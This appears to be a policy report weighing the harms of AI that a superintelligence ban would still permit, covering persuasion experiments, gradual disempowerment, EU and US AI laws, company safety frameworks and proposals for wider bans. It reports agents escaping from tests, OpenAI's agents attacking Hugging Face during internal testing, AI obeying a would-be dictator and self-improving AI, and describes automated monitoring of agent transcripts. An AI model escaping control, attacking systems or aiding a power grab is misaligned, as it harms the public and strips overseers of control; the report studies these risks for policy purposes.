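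The later effects could be better or worse than the early ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares jobs at existing firms with jobs at new ones since 1978 and argues that job losses appear before new jobs do. But Kulveit and colleagues include a model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. Labour's share of income has barely moved in a century, and it would have to fall by two thirds to reach the level in the invented example.

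### AI as a persuader

There is better evidence that AI can compete with people at changing minds, which matters for culture and politics. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win cash prizes. The debaters and several AI models then held text conversations with members of the British public, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

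The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. It raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

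The models apparently won because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A model can therefore out-persuade experts without any unusual insight into people, and the Statement on Superintelligence would leave such a model legal. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

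But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

One conversation with a persuasive chatbot is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. Years of daily conversations might, but nobody has tested that. Participants in these experiments also typically spent 14 minutes on each conversation, and it would be hard to get voters to do that without paying them. If AI persuasion turns out to be powerful, it could help whoever controls the best models, or let a small charity compete with a rich one.

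### Would people really lose control?

Some critics accept that AI could replace most workers but doubt that people would lose control as a result. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* rates such a loss of control as about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by extreme power concentration or misaligned AI.

People might keep their influence because they would still own the companies and elect the government. Shareholders already profit from businesses they don't understand, and voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. Governments already look after pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because they vote in large numbers. But workers also support generous pensions because they expect to retire one day. If hardly anyone worked, few people would have that reason to support those who didn't.

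Ownership may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues note that England's landed aristocrats were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who owns shares in today's largest companies could likewise lose power if new AI companies replaced those companies. Many people own no shares and would have to rely on their votes.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI that shared their goals might run things better and give them more of what they want. That is a fair criticism of treating every decision made by AI as a loss. However, an AI that faithfully serves a freight company will help it cut its wage bill, and one that faithfully serves a government will help it stay in office. Whether ordinary people benefit depends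 on whose instructions the AI follows. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to represent their interests, so the two sides partly agree.

Critics also say that a slow process, unlike a coup or an AI takeover, leaves time to fix problems as they appear. Smoking is an encouraging example, since the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022 despite the tobacco industry's long resistance. But that took more than half a century, and the people demanding change kept their economic power throughout. Workers replaced by AI would have less money for campaigns and no way to strike, so the problem might become harder for them to correct the longer they waited.

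*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, shared by these gradual scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. The objection is strong because mass unemployment would probably cause a political crisis well before people had lost the ability to vote, and a deep recession could dry up investment in AI. These effects might stop the process or only delay it, but a forecast that leaves them out is too pessimistic.

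### What could protect people's influence?

A limit on what AI can do is poorly suited to this problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as something that no single system or event causes, so much of the prevention has to happen after companies have released their models. A test of whether a model can do an accountant's job can't show how many accountants will lose theirs, because that also depends on the model's price, the law and what customers will accept.

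A ban on superintelligence might help a little by keeping people better than AI at something. But protecting most jobs would require keeping AI worse than people at most paid work, which would also mean giving up most of its economic benefits. Even a complete freeze on new models, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would let companies keep replacing staff with the models they already have. That could continue for years, since only about a fifth of American firms use AI.

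*Taxes on capital.* Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI to support people and subsidise human work. This would prevent poverty, but it wouldn't restore the government's dependence on workers. If the government in the example raised its tax on capital from 20% to 30%, its revenue would grow from 44 to 60, and labour's share of it would fall further, from 27% to 20%. Companies might also move their profits to countries with lower taxes.

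*Broad ownership.* People who owned part of the AI economy would have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget. In the example, workers who had owned no capital would need about 11% of the capital to get back to their old income after tax, and about 44% for that income to double along with the economy. A government could hold the shares in a fund, as Norway does, but citizens would have to trust the government to keep paying them. If people held the shares themselves, the poorest might soon have to sell them. Small shareholders also rarely have much say in what a company does.

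*Limits on AI in public decisions.* A law could require a person to make or approve important decisions, such as refusing someone a disability benefit or sending them to prison. Unlike a tax, this would keep people in jobs where the government needs their cooperation. But the law would have to give them enough time to consider each decision. An official who must approve 500 of an AI's decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because governments and companies that ignored them would save money and outcompete those that didn't.

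Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor human influence by tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions it makes and how much popular culture it produces. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments' revenue starts to look like that of oil states, though this measure could also flag a healthy democracy such as Norway. Workers may have lost much of their power by the time the figures are clearly bad, so parliaments could decide in advance what to do if labour's share of income fell below, say, 50%. They could, for example, commit to giving every citizen shares in a national fund. A later government could repeal that law, but workers would have a better chance of getting it passed now, while employers still need them.

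## Would other AI laws and company rules cover what the ban leaves out?

Other AI laws and company rules would cover part of the danger from permitted AI, but most only require developers to assess and report it. The European Commission can tell a company to withdraw a model. Among US laws and bills written to address these dangers, only two bills now before Congress would give officials a similar power. Most of the rules name biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few mention seizures of power, and almost none mention the gradual loss of human influence.

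### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest general rules now in force. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes such a risk in any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission can add other models, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

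Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it isn't conclusive proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

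- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, a company must define measurable levels of capability and explain which levels it considers acceptable, with a margin for error. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is weaker than a ban on dangerous models because the company sets the standard and decides whether its own model meets it.

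Companies don't need approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, before releasing a model. They must send the office a full risk report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it sends a shorter one at once. The office could therefore first learn about a dangerous capability on the day the model is released.

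Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can inspect them, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

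So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The first formal ones came on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that formal investigations are a possible next step.

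The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt that it applies. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts disagree with the official, Europe's strongest AI law will not cover the stage at which the most serious known agent incident took place.

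The AI Office also has to watch a growing number of models. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to bind only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

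### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

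The phrase about oversight makes the cyber part narrower than it looks. Criminals who directed a model through every step of an attack on a hospital would be overseeing the model, so the attack might not count, even if many patients died. An attack would fit the definition better if the attackers gave a program such as ARTEX a goal and left it to work.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't let anyone block a release, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual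 revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to check AI models. Early versions gave some protection from lawsuits to developers whose models passed. That protection would encourage developers to have their models inspected, but they might choose the most lenient inspector, and victims would find it harder to win compensation if the inspector had missed something.

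New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, though companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's law, SB 315, with the other two as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

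### Voluntary federal measures

The federal government tests some models before release, but only if their developers agree. President Trump went further with an executive order in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but a bigger intervention in the AI industry than any before it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded by proposing compulsory third-party testing, under which governments could block releases that posed a high risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or autonomous self-improvement.

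On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor could find a problem that managers missed, but the accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored the auditor would risk only its reputation. When officials wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models earlier that year, they had to use export controls.

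### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a power to stop models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Like California's SB 53, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as SB 53's, but it also includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", even when a person is in charge. It would therefore cover some of the human-directed attacks that SB 53 seems to miss.

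Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or when releasing it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

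The verifier would check whether the developer had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could allow a very dangerous model if it was also very useful. It would also require the verifier to compare things that are hard to measure, such as faster cancer research and a small chance of a pandemic.

If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewing a final order would require new findings. A developer that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day.

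Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. The online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* likewise concludes that the bill would give officials a lot of information but let them act only on large events. The bill's text may be broader than they suggest. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A model that could already help people make a biological weapon might qualify before anyone tried to use it that way. A company would probably argue in court that the word "imminent" must narrow the definition.

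The bill's compute threshold would also become less useful over time. Officials could raise it but not lower it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, in two years a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

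The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on emergencies. It would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow a model down, limit access to it or shut it off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do this and preserve records for investigators. Companies that ignored a shutdown order could be fined $20 million a day. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a year of fines would add up to more than a third of that revenue.

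If Congress passed both bills, it would need to reconcile some provisions. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to Homeland Security. A company that received an order from one department could argue in court that only the other had the authority to issue it.

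In Britain, Alex Sobel's "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI. A data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, so shutting it down to stop a rogue model could cut off many unrelated users. The order would also not stop a copy of the model running in another country.

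### Federal override of state law

The state laws still applied in early December 2026, despite several attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy that would treat some state laws as invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the executive branch's actions is a statute.

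The White House has had more success pressuring state politicians. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could still override the states. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The discussion draft it came from would also have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate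 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replies that companies need one set of rules for the whole country.

Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She released an outline on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

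Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January. The new Democratic majority makes a stronger version more likely to pass the House. But Trump could veto it, and his officials opposed a bill in Utah with the same compute threshold and many of the same duties.

### Companies' own frameworks

AI companies had safety frameworks before governments required them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

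Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. It now promises this only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible if a pause by one careful company would only help less careful rivals. But it makes the policy weakest when the race is closest, which is also when managers are under the most pressure to take risks. Even without the old pledge, Anthropic halted some training after its security incidents later that year.

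SB 53 gives such frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could have made the same change to a framework covered by SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

The EU's Code is stricter on this point because it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are ahead. As a signatory, Anthropic has still agreed to stop developing a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, though it can decide that a somewhat larger risk is acceptable.

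### A dangerous model before release

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model does most desk work about as well as a competent professional, so the Statement on Superintelligence would allow it. Before release, testers find that it can guide a science graduate through making a known virus that could cause a pandemic.

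If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it must already have told the Commission about it, within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or being able to reasonably foresee doing so. That notice covers computing power and not the biological finding, which the company must report by the time of release if it has signed the Code. California would get a published summary when the model came out. SB 53's 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents doesn't apply, because nobody has been hurt and the model is still under control. Federal testers would know about the finding only if the company had invited them.

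Only the company can reliably block the release. The Commission could ask the company to keep the model off the European market, but the Commission would have to find out in time, and the company could still sell the model elsewhere. California could sue if the release broke the company's own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might see the finding within days and refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model everywhere the company ran it.

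The company would probably add filters, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, declare the remaining risk acceptable and release it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released models this way. That may be sensible, since the same model could help thousands of legitimate scientists, but current laws let the company decide this without anyone else's approval.

#### If the model is open-weight

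If the company released the model's parameters, users could remove its filters and refusals. The Code requires safeguards that can withstand such tampering and suit the way the company distributes the model, so an honest signatory would find the release very hard to justify. SB 53 would only require the company to publish its assessment and follow its framework.

After the release, the Commission could order a recall and the company could delete its own copy, but thousands of other people might still have theirs. Screening of DNA orders might then be the next safeguard against the graduate. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to switch a model off completely. This might in effect ban them from releasing open-weight models, because a company can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

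Many open-weight models may fall outside these rules. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with only about 40% of the computing power that would meet the EU's threshold and 4% of what would meet the American one. The European Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk. California and the FRONTIER Act have no procedure for adding a model below their threshold, however dangerous it is.

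#### If the company uses it only internally

European law might not apply if the company kept the model for its own research. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. California would receive the regular summaries of internal risks but could not stop the company from using the model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary do so.

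Keeping the model inside the company would greatly reduce the biological danger, since only employees and people who stole it could misuse it. It would reduce other dangers much less. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and an executive planning to seize power might prefer a model that nobody outside the company had examined.

### Which hazards the rules name

The table covers the texts that list their hazards in enough detail to compare. New York's law largely follows California's.

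| Hazard | EU Code | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | One of the four main risks | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | One of the four main risks | Named, if without human oversight | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | One of the four main risks | Named | Named | Partly, through self-improvement |
| Seizure of power | Listed only as an example | Not named | Not named | Not named |
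| Gradual loss of influence | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The texts support the claim that biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks get most of the attention. The main exception is the EU's Code, which lists "concentration of power" among many examples that companies should consider when they look for further risks. But a company doesn't have to set measurable capability levels for this risk, and it has to act on the risk only if it concludes that its model creates it. An executive who wanted to seize power would be unlikely to reach that conclusion.

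Other parts of the Code might help more. Companies must protect their models against hostile insiders, explicitly including senior management. They should also consider whether a model acts without reasonable regard for the law. An auditor who took these provisions seriously might find that an executive had secretly changed a model, or that the model would help a president detain legislators.

The American definitions fit a seizure of power poorly. A coup could easily kill more than 50 people, but a model that obeyed a president would not be evading its user's control, and the president's orders could count as human oversight. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. That exception wouldn't cover an openly illegal coup, but it could cover the earlier stage, in which a leader lawfully replaces officials with obedient AI.

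Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits the model from ever helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. But Anthropic can change this rule, and the rule applies only to models that Anthropic trains to follow it.

Gradual loss of influence is even harder to fit into these laws, because they regulate one model or one developer at a time. If a thousand companies each replaced a tenth of their staff with a safe model, no developer would have an incident to report. The American definitions exclude this kind of harm because they require a single incident with deaths, injuries or property damage. The Code's "loss of control" also refers to people's ability to control a model, not their ability to influence an economy or a government that runs on AI.

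Some laws about how people use AI come closer to covering what the ban leaves out. The EU already forbids certain kinds of social scoring and limits live facial recognition by the police. The AI Act also requires human oversight when authorities use AI for sensitive decisions such as granting welfare benefits, though that duty does not apply yet. The EU did not write these rules to prevent a coup or mass unemployment, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

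## Should a ban be widened to human-level AI?

A ban that included human-level AI would remove more of the danger than a ban on superintelligence alone, but it would give up more of AI's benefits and would probably be harder to pass. The best reason to widen the ban is that human-level AI might quickly build superintelligence once it can do AI research alone. A rule against fully automated AI research would address that problem more directly. The other hazards depend heavily on how people use AI. A prominent proposal for a wider ban would also leave many human-level systems legal.

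### The case for a narrow ban

Superintelligence differs from the other dangers because people might not get a second chance. If agents of ordinary ability caused a blackout, engineers could restore the power and governments could change the law, but nobody could correct the mistake if a misaligned superintelligence took control of the world. Scher and colleagues write of the other dangers, such as biological attacks and wars, that "humanity can probably survive them". They don't think bans are usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence.

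A narrow ban also preserves more of AI's benefits. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save almost a million lives for each year earlier it arrived. If human-level AI could speed up such treatments, banning it would also lead to deaths.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, adds a political argument. He writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his proposed ban "is not about AI in general", because countries need AI for defence, science and economic competitiveness. He has shared a draft bill with Republican and Democratic congressional offices in the US. More than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties have backed ControlAI's UK bill. In a June 2026 article for Persuasion, Miotti counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada calling for binding limits, up to a ban.

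These numbers show that a narrow ban can attract broad support, but they don't show that a wider ban would lose it. ControlAI's British draft is also wider than Miotti's description, since it would restrict the development of hacking and other AI capabilities that fall well short of superintelligence. Some supporters who want ordinary AI development to continue may object once they see how much of that development the draft affects.

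### Could humanity survive the other catastrophes?

Humanity would probably survive an engineered pandemic. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European societies recovered. Even a pandemic that killed 99% of people today would leave about 80 million survivors, some of them on remote islands the disease might never reach. But an attacker could release several diseases at once, and the survivors might not be able to rebuild. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. Both figures are personal judgements, but a threefold difference is too small to justify ignoring pandemics.

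Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the country lost a war, or officials and soldiers stopped obeying. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death in 1975. Obedient AI could prevent some of these endings, because it could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler died and would not tire of doing so.

A dictatorship in one country would be a catastrophe for its citizens but not a permanent loss for humanity, because it would still face foreign rivals. A worldwide dictatorship could be permanent, because no outside power could defeat it or shelter its opponents. Human-level AI seems unlikely to let one government conquer several nuclear-armed states. If it did, humanity's survival would be less reassuring than in other catastrophes, because people could live for centuries with no prospect of regaining their freedom.

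Gradual disempowerment would kill few people directly, but it could be hard to reverse. A superintelligence ban might prevent the worst versions, which assume AI much more capable than people. But a milder version, in which citizens depend on a government that no longer needs their work, could develop with human-level AI and last as long as that government wanted.

The survivability argument is therefore fairly strong for pandemics and cyberattacks, and weaker for lasting losses of power. It also leaves out the possibility that a catastrophe humanity could survive would bring back the danger the ban was meant to remove. For example, a government that had just lost a war to an enemy with better AI might abandon the ban and start building superintelligence.

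### How short is the step to superintelligence?

Widening the ban would provide a safety margin. Companies can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a company aiming for a legal human-level system might overshoot, especially if progress comes in jumps as large as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. A ban that covered only superintelligence might not take effect until a company had built it.

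The line between human-level AI and superintelligence is also hard to define. Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity. A swarm of human-level agents might fit that description if it were large and fast enough, even though each agent would be legal on its own.

The more urgent worry is recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can automate AI research, the step to superintelligence could take only months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for when AI will be able to automate this research range from 2028 to 2033.

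Suppose, for illustration, that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take eight years of research at the 2025 pace. If AI doubled that pace, it would take four years. At ten times the pace, it would take less than ten months, and a government that waited for clear evidence of danger might not have time to pass a law.

Anthropic has published the most detailed public figures on how much AI contributes to AI research and development. Its index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, shows that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude did at least large chunks of the work under close direction in more than 90% of AI research and development.

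But in the same month, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. An AI system can lead a quarter of the tasks without doubling overall progress, because the remaining tasks may limit the pace.

The estimates have risen since then. In September, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. In November, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

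This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's August finding, because METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic compared it with what its staff could do now without AI. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, the pace would have risen to 1.4 without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.4, or about 1.4. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

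METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D, but outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which legislators would most need to see. Computing power is an obvious possible bottleneck, since a million AI systems doing research would still have to share the chips needed to test their ideas.

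Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the 26% figure means an intelligence explosion is close. He points to software companies, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code. These companies release software somewhat faster but still need programmers, and it isn't clear that their customers are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, such as deciding what is worth trying, even if AI can do every task that someone can specify.

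His argument is a good reason to expect a slower rise than the index might suggest, but it depends on people continuing to do that work. He agrees that fully automated self-improvement could upset the balance between human and AI control, and considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or a compute threshold.

A rule against AI companies letting a human-level system design its successor unsupervised would be narrower than a ban on human-level AI. A hospital, for example, could still use the same system. Both the British draft and the American bill contain such restrictions.

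Such a rule would have to define supervision. Raj reports that automated monitors at Anthropic check every agent's actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. This may be a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour, but a law that required only that a person be involved somewhere in the process could permit research that AI runs almost entirely by itself.

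### Aguirre's wider ban

FLI's head, Anthony Aguirre, proposed a wider limit before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is greatest in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act without human direction, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and even a highly intelligent, general chatbot has little autonomy if it only answers questions.

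Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence and what he calls "full" AGI, a system that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as the best human experts, without supervision. He would permit general systems at or near the level of ordinary professionals, but regulate them more strictly as they became more capable. His ban is therefore wider than a ban on superintelligence alone, but it would still permit many systems that this report calls human-level AI.

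His plan has four parts:

- Developers would report the computing power they use above 10²⁵ operations for training, or 10¹⁸ operations a second for running a model.
- Governments would limit the total computing power behind a model to 10²⁷ operations and the speed at which it runs to 10²⁰ operations a second.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness, and executives could face personal liability.
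- Regulators would license AI in tiers, with the most capable systems needing proof of safety before development.

Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft, and when it was proposed, no model had been trained with that much computing power. Like other compute thresholds, it would weaken as methods improved. One study found that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre accepts that the limit would not stay useful for long if the same were true of the most capable systems.

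The speed limit is more unusual, because it could restrict how many copies of a model work together. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to produce text at the speed of human thought. If the limit applied to a whole connected fleet, 30,000 copies running at that speed would use 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, just under the limit of 10²⁰. At five times human speed, they would use 4.5 times the limit.

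But the number of agents this would allow depends heavily on the model. A more efficient model he mentions needs a tenth as much, so the same limit would permit over 300,000 copies at human speed. Models that reason at length can need hundreds or thousands of times more, which would reduce the number to a few hundred or a few dozen. A company might also split its agents into officially unrelated groups.

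Liability would encourage companies to build safer systems without waiting for a regulator. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay for a pandemic that costs more than everything it owns. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right tool for preventing large-scale public risks and treats it mainly as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they set up a licensing system. He would also let judges halt dangerous projects before they cause harm.

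Aguirre's plan would reduce some hazards from permitted AI more than others. Limiting autonomy would make runaway agents less dangerous, but a virologist who wanted to build a weapon would not need an autonomous assistant. He suggests stricter licensing for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. He also wants no safety exemption for open-weight models. He expects "huge labor displacement" over several years even if governments adopt his ban, and proposes some form of universal basic income or assets.

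Aguirre's three properties may also be hard to keep separate. He concedes that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Someone could download a passive open-weight model and connect it to software that lets it act, without any new training.

Aguirre thinks his ban would sacrifice surprisingly little because existing AI still has so many unused applications. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of the GPT-4 generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. Webb may be right about growth, but Aguirre's claim that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a delay is wrong for people who would die before a treatment arrived.

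### Regulating uses and harms instead

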